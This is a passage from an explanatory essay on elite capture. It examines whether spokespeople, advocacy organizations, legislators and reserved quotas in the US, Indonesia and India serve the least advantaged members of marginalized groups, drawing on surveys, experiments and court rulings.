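If this carries over to politics, telling an audience that spokespeople tend to be privileged won't help much unless the audience also learns roughly how much more likely privileged people are to be heard. But the experiment had only 62 undergraduates in each version, and a task with balls in an urn is very different from a newsroom. As a more political example, Brundage and colleagues note that American state legislators tend to think their constituents are more conservative than they are, especially about gun control, where conservatives contact them far more often. A legislator who knows that her mail is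 biased, but not by how much, could still make this mistake. The researchers caution that few if any studies test the mechanism directly outside the laboratory.

### Three different failures

So far the example has been about opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* counts whatever goes unvoiced as one component of representation, and gives opinions, interests and perspectives as examples. Critics of spokespeople often don't distinguish between these, but one can go unvoiced while a group's spokespeople still voice the others.

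**Unrepresentative opinion** means that the members who are heard want something different, on average, from the group as a whole. The gap between 37% and 66% reflects this difference, which reweighting can sometimes correct.

**Missing experience.** Selection can leave nobody in the room who has lived through what is being discussed. Suppose that 90 of the 9,000 worse-off members have been evicted, and that each has the same 0.5% chance of being heard. The chance that none of them is among the 245 is then 64%. If outsiders had instead picked 245 members at random, it would be about 11%. Reweighting can't fix this, because no evicted tenant is present whose answer could be given more weight. This can happen even when both classes agree about the policy. Everyone might want to help evicted tenants while nobody present knows that the notices arrive in a language many tenants can't read. A single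 evicted tenant might be enough to supply that fact, though she would be a very poor sample of the group's opinion.

**Steering of benefits.** Spokespeople use their position to direct money, jobs or attention toward themselves. Suppose a foundation gives the group $1 million and lets its 245 spokespeople decide how to spend it. An equal split would give each member $100. If the spokespeople set aside half for their own fellowships and consulting fees, they would get about $2,000 each, and splitting the rest equally among the other members would give each about $50. They could do this even if they reported everyone's opinions accurately and included several evicted tenants. A random sample of 245 members could do it too, so making spokespeople more representative doesn't remove the temptation. Preventing it depends on whether the rest of the group can see where the money went and replace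 the people who spent it.

An unrepresentative spokesperson may also gain nothing for herself. For example, a professor might give up her evenings to campaign for something she sincerely but wrongly believes poorer members want.

### How audiences choose

In the example, outsiders hear all 245 people who reach positions of influence. In practice, a journalist or committee usually picks one or two of them, which adds another stage of selection.

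Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, argues that this choice is what makes someone an unelected spokesperson. Her main case comes from Martin Luther King's account of the Montgomery bus boycott. On its fourth day, in December 1955, a delegation met the city's leaders, and the mayor asked, "Who is the spokesman?" Everyone looked at King, and the mayor told him to come forward and make his statement. King was willing and had the boycotters' support, but Salkin thinks neither is necessary, and that people can become spokespeople against their will or without knowing it.

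Salkin's *Speaking for Others* lists four ways an audience can make someone a group's spokesperson. It can treat her words as the group's own, treat her as a credible source on what the group wants, rely on her testimony about it, or invite her to stand in for the group. Helen's offer to Táíwò comes close to the fourth.

Selection by audiences can create a bias where there was none. In the earlier version, where 66% of each class supports the policy, the heard members represent the group's opinion perfectly. But if an editor dislikes the policy and is twice as likely to call an opponent as a supporter, only 49% of the people she calls will support it. She needn't be doing this on purpose. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) starts from the observation that news sources often decide what to pass on by how well it fits what their audience already believes.

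An audience can also make spokespeople more representative. In the original example, if the editor called only worse-off members, 70% of the people she reached would support the policy, close to the 66% support in the entire group. Taken literally, the slogan "centre the most marginalized" means doing something like this. This approach would fail if the 45 worse-off members she could reach were unlike the rest of their class. A single call would be unreliable in any case, because even a person picked at random from the entire group would have a 34% chance of opposing the policy.

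Salkin proposes a test for when an audience may treat someone as a spokesperson. It must be reasonable to believe that she has the relevant knowledge. She must also be willing, and she must have the group's authorization or be someone who would get it. Any presumption against choosing her must be answered. The knowledge requirement addresses the problem of spokespeople who lack the relevant experience, and the authorization requirement addresses the problem of those whose opinions don't represent the group's. Neither stops an authorized, knowledgeable spokesperson from steering benefits to herself afterwards. Salkin admits that the conditions are difficult to meet, and editors working to a deadline probably won't try to meet them.

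A group can't avoid the problem by refusing to have spokespeople. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, describes how the American women's liberation movement tried this. She names three ways to establish what a large group thinks: a vote, an opinion survey, or a meeting that selects people to speak for it. The movement used none of them to communicate with the public, so reporters turned to women who had attracted public attention for other reasons. Many of these women said they represented nobody, but the press treated them as spokeswomen anyway. Since the movement hadn't appointed them, it couldn't remove them. Other activists resented these "stars" and attacked them. Freeman thought the attacks made things worse, because a woman who went through them either left the movement or stopped feeling responsible to the others in it.

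## Do advocacy groups and leaders speak for their least advantaged members?

Most marginalized groups in the United States now have organizations that claim to speak for them, unlike the movement that Freeman described. In *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, the political scientist Dara Strolovitch counts over 1,000 progressive national organizations in 2007, including 147 for economic justice, 125 for women's rights and 51 for Black Americans. Researchers can check what these organizations work on and which of their members benefit.

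Most of this research is about whether organizations and politicians act for the worse-off members of a group, rather than what happens when an outsider defers to those organizations or politicians. It still bears on Táíwò's argument, because if an organization neglects its poorer members' problems, an outsider who defers to it will probably neglect them too.

### What national organizations work on

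Strolovitch, in *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), surveyed 286 national organizations and interviewed officials at forty. She sorted policy issues by whom they affect, and chose a different set for each type of organization. Two of the sets looked like this:

| Whom the issue affects | Women's organizations | Economic justice organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the country | Social Security | Social Security |
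| Members in general | Violence against women | Welfare reform |
| A better-off subgroup | Affirmative action in higher education | The minimum wage |
| A worse-off subgroup | Welfare reform | Public funding for reproductive health services |

The better-off subgroup is better off only in comparison with the organization's other members. Women who go to college still face sex discrimination, but they have advantages that women on welfare lack.

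Officials rated how active their organization had been on each issue, from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active). Most organizations were significantly less active on the issue affecting a worse-off subgroup than on the one affecting a better-off subgroup. This was true even when the worse-off subgroup's issue affected more people, and after Strolovitch controlled for other possible explanations. For example, women's organizations and Black organizations were far more active on affirmative action in higher education than on the 1996 welfare reform law, which had major consequences for low-income women and people of color.

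Organizations focused on economics, like those focused on identity, neglected an issue that involved both. Only eight of the 66 economic justice organizations did anything about public funding for reproductive health services, which matters most to low-income women. As a group, the 66 had an average score of 1.16 on the issue, the lowest for any type of organization on any of the 22 issues in the survey. One director told Strolovitch that his organization focused on "economic questions". Another said that when his organization did get involved, it just signed on to "other people's stuff". Reproductive rights organizations did somewhat more about public funding, but they put much more effort into late-term abortion and insurance coverage.

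In *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), Strolovitch reports that officials at advocacy groups sincerely wanted to represent their disadvantaged members. But they described issues affecting those members as narrow, and issues affecting better-off members as if they concerned nearly everybody. Many also assumed that another organization would deal with the neglected issues, or that the benefits of their other work would trickle down to disadvantaged members. Táíwò calls this trickle-down hope racial Reaganomics.

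A coalition lets a women's organization and a civil rights organization share the work on an issue that affects Black women. Strolovitch found that organizations were somewhat more likely to form coalitions on such issues, but put less energy into those coalitions than into others. They rarely went to court, and when they did, it was more often for a better-off subgroup.

The survey relies on officials' own ratings. Officials who wanted to look good would probably have exaggerated their work for the poorest members, so the real gap would be larger than the measured one. The choice of issues is a more serious weakness. The survey uses only one issue for each subgroup, and an organization might have been more active on affirmative action because opponents were attacking it that year or because the organization thought it could win. These reasons are less likely to explain the whole gap because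 the pattern appears across many types of organization.

Some organizations did better. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, Strolovitch lists practices that she calls affirmative advocacy:

- adopting decision rules that move issues affecting worse-off members up the agenda
- building strong ties with state and local groups that are in closer touch with those members
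- putting leaders from the worse-off subgroups on staff and boards
- teaching better-off members how their interests depend on those of the others, and opposing discriminatory attitudes among the public.

She drew the list from organizations that already used these practices, and those organizations probably cared more about their poorest members to begin with. It's therefore hard to know how much the practices achieve by themselves. The third practice also has the problem that Táíwò had with Helen. A board that recruits a Black woman to represent poor Black women may choose someone who isn't poor, such as a lawyer.

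Strolovitch surveyed organizations again in 2007 and found that the disparity had grown under the constraints of the War on Terror and Republican control of the federal government. The organizations' officials were far more likely to say that issues affecting their worse-off members had become harder to pursue. This suggests that an organization's poorest members are the first to lose when it has to choose which issues to pursue.

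### AIDS and secondary marginalization

The officials Strolovitch interviewed mostly overlooked their least advantaged members, while Cathy Cohen's *The Boundaries of Blackness* (1999) describes leaders who kept such members at a distance. Cohen, also a political scientist, studied how Black newspapers, churches, civil rights organizations and politicians responded to the AIDS epidemic in the United States. AIDS affected Black Americans disproportionately, but she argues that established leaders were slow to treat it as a problem for the whole group, largely because they associated it with gay men and people who injected drugs.

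Cohen uses the term "secondary marginalization" to describe how the better-placed members of a marginalized group decide which other members are respectable enough to represent it and withhold the group's support from the rest. She argues that Black leaders' position encouraged this, because they had won some acceptance from white society by showing that Black people met its standards, and they feared that stigmatized members would jeopardize that acceptance.

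Her study adds another reason why members' interests can conflict, beyond Táíwò's point that richer members have fewer problems. Gay Black men with AIDS needed publicity, which leaders concerned with the group's reputation might want to avoid. But AIDS carried an unusual stigma, so the case is better evidence of how badly leaders can neglect some members than of how they usually behave.

### The California study

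*Reliable Representatives* (Do 2024), a draft paper, reaches a much more favorable conclusion about organizations that lobby for Black, Latino and Asian Americans. When a California legislative committee considers a bill, its staff write an analysis listing the organizations that sent letters for or against it. Do collected 256,522 of these analyses, covering 55,786 bills from 1997 to 2018. His research assistants went through the organizations' names and mission statements and identified 1,887 that explicitly worked for a racial or ethnic group.

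He then counted how many of their letters concerned the issues that Strolovitch had chosen for each type of organization:

| Organizations | Worse-off subgroup | Better-off subgroup | Members in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Violence against women: about 2% | Affirmative action in government contracts: 0.6% | Discrimination and hate crimes: about 2% |
| Black | Welfare: 5% | Affirmative action in higher education: 2% | Racial profiling: 4% |
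| Latino | Welfare: 9% | Affirmative action in higher education: under 1% | Census undercount: under 1% |

All three types of organization wrote more letters about the worse-off subgroup's issue than about the better-off subgroup's. Because these issues made up a small share of the letters, Do also had ten students classify the bills more broadly by whom they would affect. The difference narrowed but still favored worse-off members.

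Do also compared the organizations' positions with public opinion. He asked 2,000 people about nineteen policies taken from real bills, placed people and organizations on the same ideological scale, and calculated how much their distributions overlapped. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. He used college education as a stand-in for being better off.

The largest gap was among Black men, whose overlap with Black organizations was 0.773 for those with more college education and 0.685 for those with less. Among Latinas, overlap was higher for the less educated (0.423) than for the more educated (0.36). Most of the other gaps were tiny. The paper concludes that the organizations lean at most slightly toward better-off members.

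The scores are also low for some groups as a whole. Latino and Asian organizations had an overlap below 0.5 with their own group at both levels of education, so they might represent everyone in the group equally poorly. The method probably explains part of this. It puts an organization that took no position on a bill in the middle of the scale, along with people who answered "don't know", and an organization that writes only about its own specialty will take no position on most bills.

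### Why the two studies disagree

Strolovitch studied women's, economic justice and other organizations as well as racial and ethnic ones, whereas Do studied only racial and ethnic organizations. He thinks this difference matters because a shared history of discrimination gives members of a racial group a strong sense that their fates are linked. But Strolovitch found the usual bias among Black organizations too, so the studies' findings must also differ for other reasons.

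The most likely explanation is that they measured attention differently. Strolovitch asked officials how hard they worked on an issue, while Do counted letters, and the number of letters depends on the number of bills. Suppose legislators propose 90 bills on welfare and ten on affirmative action, and a group writes about a third of each. It will send 30 letters on welfare and about three on affirmative action without caring more about welfare. California voters had banned affirmative action in public universities and state contracting in 1996, the year before Do's data begin, so legislators had less room to propose it. Do's hypothesis explicitly covers only issues that came before the legislature. To show that organizations favored their poorer members, he would have to compare the share of welfare bills they wrote about with the share of affirmative action bills.

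A letter also takes an organization little effort. Strolovitch found that organizations often gave worse-off members symbolic support and saved their best efforts for other issues. A count of letters can't distinguish symbolic support from best efforts, but letters are a public record of what organizations did, while officials may misremember or flatter themselves. Do, who worked as a legislative aide before his doctorate, adds that lobbyists often deliver the letters in person and that legislators scroll through the lists before they vote.

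Another difference is that Strolovitch compared what each organization did on different issues, while Do pooled the letters of 1,887 organizations. Those could include many small organizations that serve only poor people or women. If a large Asian civil rights organization never wrote about domestic violence but twenty Asian women's shelters did, Asian organizations as a whole would look attentive to it. The studies could both be right if the typical organization neglects its worst-off members but the field as a whole covers their problems. An outsider would then learn about those problems by reading all the letters, but not by asking only the best-known organization.

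Do suggests that where organizations work could matter too, because national politics may push them to be more strategic and favor elites. But Marchetti (2015), in *How interest group advocacy is shaped by state policy environments*, found that neglect was common in the states. She asked 204 organizations in fourteen states about their agendas for the 2010–11 legislative year. The organizations represented people disadvantaged by race, gender, class, sexuality or disability, and most had no issue on their agenda that addressed members with more than one kind of disadvantage, such as low-income mothers. The figures for organizations and states come from *Consider the Context* (2015), the journal article on which her account is based.

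Her results give some reason to expect better of California. Organizations paid more attention to their least advantaged members in states with more professional legislatures, meaning longer sessions, better pay and more staff, and California's legislature works full time. They also paid more attention where more legislators were women. An increase of 25 percentage points in women's share of seats, roughly the difference between Tennessee and Colorado, was associated with one more issue on an organization's agenda.

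Marchetti also found that organizations that met legislators more often paid slightly less attention to these members. She reads this as a sign that politicians can co-opt the organizations that lobby them. Such co-optation would fit Táíwò's worry about who gets into the room, though it would also mean that being there changes people. But the causation could run the other way, if legislators prefer to meet organizations with mainstream agendas.

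Finally, the studies cover different periods. Strolovitch ran her main survey in 2000, while Do's data continue until 2018. Using his broader classification, Do found that attention to worse-off members generally rose from the later 2000s. Organizations may have learned from criticism like Strolovitch's. That would support her corrective practices, though nobody has shown that they caused the rise.

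Do has his own explanation for why the organizations would advocate for their poor members. Legislators don't know how voters will react to a bill, so they rely on organizations to tell them, and they believe an organization only if they think it speaks for its group. Taking up the problems of poor members may annoy donors, so it is a credible sign that the organization isn't just working for its elite. Legislators and members can check by looking up its letters.

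This part of Do's account comes closest to deference, because a legislator who trusts an organization's report about its group may be taking the organization's word. Voters may do the same. *Achieving Representation Through Racial Minority Interest Groups (RMIG) in the United States* (Do 2022) describes experiments in which such an organization's endorsement influenced people's choice of candidate. If Do is right, deference could even make organizations more representative, provided legislators and voters check whom the organizations work for and stop listening to those that ignore poor members.

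### What motivates Black legislators

A leader can belong to a group's elite and still care about its other members. Broockman tested this in *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests* (2013), using an idea from a Black state legislator. The legislator told Broockman that he answered every letter from a Black person outside his district and that his white colleagues didn't. People outside his district can't vote for him, so he gains little by helping them.

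In November 2010, Broockman emailed all 6,928 state legislators in the United States under the name Tyrone Washington, a name most readers would take to be a Black man's. The emails said he had lost his job and asked how to get unemployment benefits. Half of them, chosen at random, said he lived in the legislator's district, and the other half said he lived in a distant city in the same state. Broockman was left with 5,593 emails after removing those that bounced and those sent to legislators who might have seen one another's copies.

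Legislators answered 55.5% of the emails from their own district but only 28.9% of those from elsewhere. The gap was 27.5 percentage points among nonblack legislators and 14.7 among Black ones. Broockman concludes that Black legislators care less about political reward when they help Black people, and more about the people themselves.

Before any adjustment, Black legislators were only slightly more likely than others to answer emails from outside their district, and their response rate fell less partly because it started lower. Broockman's estimates imply that they answered about 46% of emails from their own district and 32% from elsewhere, compared with 56% and 29% for other legislators. But many of the nonblack legislators were Republicans or represented districts with few Black residents. When he compared legislators of the same party from similar districts, both groups answered local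 emails about equally often, and the fall was 18.5 points smaller among Black legislators.

Broockman finds it unlikely that Black legislators were thinking about a future statewide campaign, in which the distant Tyrone could vote for them. The result held in states where Barack Obama had won less than 45% of the vote in 2008 and a Black Democrat therefore had little chance of winning statewide office. It also held when Tyrone claimed to live more than 200 miles away.

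Broockman's experiment is evidence against the idea that a group's elite only looks after itself. Tyrone, the sender, was unemployed, and Broockman deliberately put grammatical mistakes in his email, so he was unlikely to seem a useful contact. But since every email came from the same poor man, the experiment can't show whether Black legislators would have treated a Black lawyer better. Broockman cites other research in which politicians favored people of their own class and race. Those two preferences would conflict when a poor Black constituent writes to a well-off Black legislator.

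Answering an email is also much easier than changing an agenda, and the median reply was about 50 words long. A legislator might gladly explain how to claim unemployment benefits and still spend the session on a bill that helps Black business owners. The officials in Strolovitch's study were sincere too, but they still treated poor members' problems as a side issue.

Studies of what legislators do in office are fairly encouraging. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Strolovitch summarizes research in which legislators of color were more likely than white legislators to sponsor and support both social welfare and civil rights bills. She also cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who found that constituents near the top quarter of the income distribution had almost three times as much influence on senators' votes as those near the bottom quarter. Even if a marginalized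 group's leaders serve its poor members badly, those members may be worse off without them.

### When spokespeople and members want different things

Opinion polls show directly what members think, which agendas and motives do not. In a few cases, poll results differ sharply from what prominent people say on a group's behalf.

After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, many activists called for defunding or abolishing the police in the name of Black Americans. In a Gallup survey that summer, 61% of Black respondents wanted the police to spend the same amount of time in their area as they already did, 20% wanted them to spend more and 19% wanted less (*Black Americans Want Police to Retain Local Presence*, 2020). A city council that deferred to abolitionists about how many patrols Black residents wanted would have followed the preference of about a fifth of those residents.

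But the question was only about how much time police spend in an area. Someone who wants as many patrols as before may also want officers to stop shooting people. In another Gallup survey that summer, 88% of Black Americans said policing needed major changes. The activists were therefore closer to Black Americans' views on whether there was a problem than on one of the proposed solutions.

The word "Latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", is a simpler case. By 2020 it was common in universities and among some politicians and companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of Hispanic adults published that year, 23% had heard of the word and 3% used it to describe themselves. In a new Pew survey published in 2024, 47% had heard of it, but only 4% used it.

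The 4% doesn't measure how many people object to the word, because someone can decline to use it for herself without minding when others do. Neither Pew nor Gallup surveyed spokespeople, so their polls can't show how unusual these gaps are. People remember these gaps because they are large, so Do's comparison of nineteen policies is a better guide to the typical case. It found only small differences between better-off and worse-off members.

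### Professional patients

Organizations and legislators usually already hold their positions when others turn to them for a group's views. In health care, the people seeking patients' views often choose and train the patients who serve as spokespeople. El Enany (2013) explains in the doctoral thesis *Service User Involvement in Healthcare Service Development* that British health policy has encouraged services to involve patients in planning at every level, from their own treatment to the design of services.

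El Enany, Currie and Lockett (2013), in *A paradox in healthcare service development*, studied patient involvement in mental health services between 2008 and 2012. They found that the patients involved were unrepresentative for two reasons. Only some patients, presumably a minority, put themselves forward. Professionals then chose among these volunteers, and educated and socialized them for the role.

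Choosing which patients take part is another selection filter, like an editor calling the people she agrees with. Training can also change what the chosen patients think. A patient who spends two years on a committee may learn how budgets work and which requests managers consider realistic. She becomes more useful in meetings, but she may also start to see the service as its staff do. Choosing patients by lottery would fix the selection problem but wouldn't stop training from changing their views.

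This is not straightforward evidence against deference. El Enany and colleagues note that earlier research found patient involvement tokenistic as well as unrepresentative, meaning that staff invited patients to speak and then paid little attention. Professionals who choose agreeable patients have little need to defer to them. They can present a decision they have already made as what patients wanted, and anyone outside the service who defers to the patient on the committee will be deferring to the staff.

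## Who benefits when money or seats are set aside for a disadvantaged group?

Governments and donors set aside money, jobs and offices for disadvantaged groups on a far larger scale than British health services set aside committee seats for patients. Because they record who receives these benefits, researchers can measure how much goes to a group's better-placed members. Economists were studying this problem, which they called elite capture, well before Táíwò applied the term to deference.

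### Local government and local elites

The economists were debating decentralization, which moves power and money from national to local government. Local officials usually know more about who is poor than national officials do. But local elites may find it easier to take over a village council than a national government, a worry that goes back to the Federalist Papers of 1787.

Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), built a mathematical model to work out when this worry is justified. Two parties compete for poor, middle-income and rich voters. Informed voters choose partly by what each party's policies would do for them, while campaign spending sways the uninformed. A lobby of rich citizens gives money to parties in return for policies it likes. A party that wants to win will then give voters' welfare these weights:

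weight of a poor voter = share of poor voters who are informed

weight of a rich voter = share of rich voters who are informed + ℓ × χ × G

Here ℓ is the fraction of rich people who pay into the lobby, χ is how effectively campaign money wins votes, and G is the party's chance of winning. If 20% of poor voters and 80% of rich voters are informed, a rich voter counts four times as much as a poor one before any donations. If half of the rich pay into the lobby, χ is 0.6 and the party has an even chance of winning, donations add 0.15 to a rich voter's weight, making it almost five times a poor voter's. If every voter were informed, all the weights would be equal.

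In the model, either local or national government can be easier to capture. The rich may organize more easily in a small district, and voters may know less about local politics because the media cover it less. But local elections can be harder to predict, which makes it less worthwhile to buy influence with the party that usually wins. In one version of the model, decentralization increases capture in the most unequal districts and reduces it in the more equal ones.

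Economists such as Jean-Philippe Platteau studied the same danger in community-driven development, where donors fund local projects and let residents decide how to spend the money. The World Bank had put $85 billion into local participatory projects over the previous ten years, according to a 2012 press release from the bank. Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed the evidence on such projects for the bank in *Localizing Development* and concluded that participation can't make up for a weak state, and that these projects need strong support from central government to work. Rao compared a good project to a sandwich, with participation from below and supervision from above. The review also found that most of the bank's participatory projects paid too little attention to local context and were monitored too poorly to learn from.

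Getting more people to attend a meeting doesn't necessarily give them more influence over its decisions. In an experiment in Kenya (Sheely 2015), an environmental organization mobilized people to attend a local government planning meeting. Many more people came, but the projects they asked for were no more likely to go ahead. The final allocations still departed from what people had requested, though in different ways, which Sheely takes as a sign that elites can adapt to greater participation.

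### Cash, rice and health insurance in Indonesia

In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) estimated how much harm elites do by taking more than their share of Indonesian welfare programs. They surveyed 3,998 households in 400 villages and asked them to name their neighborhood's leaders and the leaders' relatives. A household counted as elite if at least two other households named it. They separated formal leaders, who held government positions, from informal ones such as teachers and religious leaders. They compared elite households with non-elite households that consumed about the same amount per person.

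Formal leaders and their relatives were about 5 percentage points more likely to get cash from a temporary program, 8 points more likely to get free health insurance and 3 points more likely to get subsidized rice. Informal leaders are well known and respected, but they and their relatives were 6 to 7 points less likely to get each of these benefits. In a 2013 version of the paper, Alatas and colleagues reported that formal leaders gained their advantage when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists of who should get them.

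The researchers also ran an experiment on a newer program, which gave poor families cash if they met conditions such as sending their children to school. In half of the villages, government staff chose recipients with a statistical test of poverty based on measures such as household assets. In the others, people at a meeting ranked households from richest to poorest. Half of these meetings were open to everyone, and half only to invited local leaders. If leaders were inclined to direct the aid to themselves, the closed meetings should have favored them more than the open ones.

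Formal leaders and their relatives were 3 to 4 percentage points less likely than similar households to get the money under either method, and they did no better in closed meetings, where leaders met alone. The estimate for closed meetings is imprecise, but it makes an extra advantage of more than about 2 points unlikely. The researchers suggest that this program was harder to abuse because only about 12% of households received it. A village official would find it much harder to pass as one of the poorest people in the village than as someone with a middling income.

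To see how much capture could matter in the worst case, health insurance, Alatas and colleagues multiplied three numbers. Formal elites made up about 15% of the population, their chance of getting insurance was higher by 8 points on a base of 42%, and they were 9% richer than other people:

0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

With capture, the average recipient was about 0.3% richer than the average recipient would have been without it, so the benefits still went to people who were almost as poor. A fuller calculation that gave more weight to money received by poorer households led to a similar conclusion. Insurance achieved about 62% of the good it could have done if it had gone to exactly the poorest households. Removing the formal leaders' advantage would raise this to 63%, while carrying out the poverty test properly would raise it to 78%. Ending capture by formal leaders would add an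 average of about half a percentage point across the four programs. The researchers conclude that governments should worry less about capture by local leaders and more about competent administration.

The loss is small largely because the leaders were hardly richer than their neighbors. If they had been twice as rich, the same multiplication would give nearly 3%. A tenured professor and a cleaner of the same race are much further apart than an Indonesian village official and a neighboring farmer. The study also recorded only whether households got a benefit, so these figures wouldn't include any rice that officials sold before distribution.

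### India's creamy layer

India's "reservation" system sets aside a share of government jobs and university places for disadvantaged groups. These include the Scheduled Castes, mostly Dalits, whom other Hindus traditionally treated as untouchable, and the Other Backward Classes (OBCs), a broad category of castes disadvantaged in other ways. Each category contains many castes, and each caste contains richer and poorer people, so a quota can miss those who need it most by favoring the better-off castes in a category or the richer people in a caste. Indian law has a separate remedy for each problem.

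The first remedy excludes individuals. In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), India's Supreme Court ruled that the most advanced members of the OBCs, known as the "creamy layer", should not benefit from the quota. Justice Jeevan Reddy gave the example of someone who joins the elite civil service. Her children will have every opportunity, so reserving places for them may deprive other members of the class. The government's side had argued that a few successful people don't make a caste advanced. Reddy agreed that the quota was for groups, but thought removing the successful members would leave a group that was truly disadvantaged.

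This didn't stop some castes from doing far better than others. In 2017 the government set up a commission under G. Rohini, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, to find out how OBC castes were sharing the quota. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Sub-Categorisation of OBCs*, a summary for exam candidates, the commission analyzed 130,000 central government jobs filled over five years and admissions to central universities and institutes over three. Business Standard reports much the same results:

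| OBC castes | Share of reserved jobs and places |
|---|---|
| Ten castes | 24.95% |
| The top quarter of castes, out of about 2,600 | 97% |
| 994 castes | 2.68% |
| 983 castes | None |

These figures probably exaggerate the inequality, because they don't account for the size of each caste. The commission had no up-to-date population data, and the ten most successful castes may be very large, while many of the 983 may be tiny. If there were 500 million OBCs and a lottery gave out the 130,000 jobs, a caste with 2,000 members would get about half a job on average, and would probably get none. To judge how unfair the distribution is, the commission would have needed to compare each caste's share of jobs with its share of the population.

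Deccan Herald reported that the commission was likely to propose a separate quota of 8–10% for about 1,900 castes that were getting only seven of every 270 reserved places. The commission submitted its report in July 2023, but according to the advocacy site OBC Rights, the government has not published it. An opinion piece in South First (2025) argues for raising the 50% ceiling on reservation so that castes with little or no representation can gain places. This would avoid taking places from other disadvantaged castes, but unless some of the new places were set aside for the least represented castes, the castes that already do best would probably win most of them.

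### Dividing a quota

The second remedy, called sub-classification, gives particular castes their own share of a quota. In 1975 the state of Punjab reserved half of its Scheduled Caste quota for the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs. In 2004 the Supreme Court of India struck down a similar law in Andhra Pradesh, ruling that the Scheduled Castes formed a single class that states couldn't divide. The court overruled that decision by six votes to one in August 2024, in *The State of Punjab & Ors. Versus Davinder Singh & Ors* (2024).

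Chief Justice Chandrachud cited evidence that the Scheduled Castes had reproduced the caste hierarchy among themselves. In 79% of the 1,589 villages studied in Gujarat, higher Dalit sub-castes kept lower ones out of Dalit temples. In Andhra Pradesh, 12.9% of Malas could read in 1971, compared with 6.2% of Madigas, whose traditional leather work had a lower status than the Malas' weaving. An official who assumed that any Dalit could speak for all Dalits would have missed these divisions.

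The ruling allows states to sub-classify but doesn't require it. A state that does so must show with data that the favored castes are more disadvantaged than the rest and lack adequate representation in its services. Counting jobs isn't enough to show this lack of representation, because one caste might hold the senior posts while another fills the junior ones. The state can't give the favored castes every reserved place. If they leave places unfilled, it can let other Scheduled Castes fill them that year or save them for the favored castes until the next year.

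Justice Trivedi, the dissenter, objected that states have no power to divide the quota. Under the constitution, only Parliament can change the list of Scheduled Castes once the president has issued it, and she thought that dividing the list amounted to tampering with it. The majority replied that dividing the quota neither adds castes to the list nor removes them. When B. R. Ambedkar proposed the rule to the assembly that drafted the constitution, he said it was meant to keep political factors from disturbing the list. A state government that can divide the quota could favor castes whose votes it needs, so a measure meant to correct capture could become another form of it. To guard against this, the majority requires states to support any division with data that courts can review.

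The judges in 2004 had suggested giving extra training to castes that weren't getting their share, to help them compete. Training would help people at an earlier stage of selection without taking places from anyone. But it would take years, and in the meantime the better-placed castes would keep most of the jobs.

Sub-classification doesn't help the poorer members of the castes it favors. A Balmiki civil servant's daughter is more likely to qualify for a place reserved for Balmikis than a Balmiki street sweeper's daughter. Justice Gavai therefore wanted states to exclude the better-off members, known as the creamy layer, from the Scheduled Castes quota as well. Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories* records that Justices Nath and Sharma agreed. The chief justice's opinion doesn't mention the idea. Gavai contrasted a senior official's child with a village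 school pupil whose parents are uneducated. He would not exclude someone who had used the quota to get work only as a sweeper or an office messenger.

Whether to exclude richer Dalits depends partly on what the quota is for. If it is meant to give opportunities to people who lack them, the official's child has a weak claim. But the court has also said that reservation is meant to give excluded groups a share in running the state. If few poorer Dalits yet have the qualifications for senior posts, excluding richer ones might leave the group with less power. A landlord may also turn a Dalit tenant away because of her caste even if she earns a high salary.

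### Women at the head of village councils

A reserved job mainly benefits the person who gets it and her family, but whoever holds a reserved political office makes decisions for other people. Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved the headships of a third of its village councils, chosen at random, for women. Villages that elect a woman without a quota might already differ from their neighbors, but random selection rules this out as an explanation for differences in what the councils do.

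*Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared spending in 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Leaders invested more in the infrastructure that their own sex needed most. An earlier version of the paper, covering 165 councils, found that women put more money into water, fuel and roads, while men put more into education. Village women were also more likely to take part in politics when a woman led the council.

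According to a French summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, the women leaders served other women better because they wanted much the same things themselves, not because they were more responsive to women's requests than to men's. For example, a council head who has to fetch water, or who grew up fetching it, knows that the village needs a well without consulting anyone. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the gap in views between the women who got a hearing and those who didn't was apparently small, at least on these questions.

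This supports the hope that a few members of a group can do a lot for the others. But it's a more favorable case than Helen's phone call. The quota required only that the head be a woman, and voters chose which one. She also controlled a budget, so she didn't have to persuade somebody else to act. The finding also doesn't show whether poorer women gained as much as richer ones. A council could build more wells but put them near the better houses, which would help women as a group but leave the poorest with a long walk to get water.

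### From benefits to authority

Some findings about money and seats should also apply to deference. India's experience with quotas suggests that choosing a spokesperson from a narrower category will help only partly. A newspaper that looks for a Madiga writer instead of any Dalit writer may correct the imbalance among Dalit castes, but not the one between richer and poorer Madigas.

The small loss in Indonesia is much less reassuring about deference. When a village head wrongly gets a health insurance card, at most one poorer household misses out on a card. But if he tells the ministry that villagers want insurance when most would rather have rice, and the ministry takes his word for it, it will spend the whole budget on the wrong thing, even if he takes nothing for himself. The harm from deference therefore depends on how much is decided on the spokesperson's word, which may have little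 to do with how much the spokesperson gains.

Elite capture of deference is also harder to audit. Alatas and colleagues could compare each recipient with her neighbors, and the Rohini Commission could sort jobs by caste. Nobody records when an editor or a city council accepts someone's word about what a group thinks. Even with such a record, an auditor would need to know what the group's members thought. A survey can show this for a simple question, such as whether people want more police patrols, but it's much less useful when people haven't considered the question. If a standpoint is something people have to work out together, as the achievement thesis holds, the members may not have a settled view against which to check the spokesperson's account.

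## Should outsiders ever defer to marginalized people's testimony?

Much of what marginalized people tell outsiders is about their own lives, such as what happened to them or how something affected them. They are not speaking for other people, unlike a village head who tells a ministry what villagers want. Several philosophers argue that outsiders should usually take a person's word about her own experience, and their argument doesn't require her to be typical of her group.

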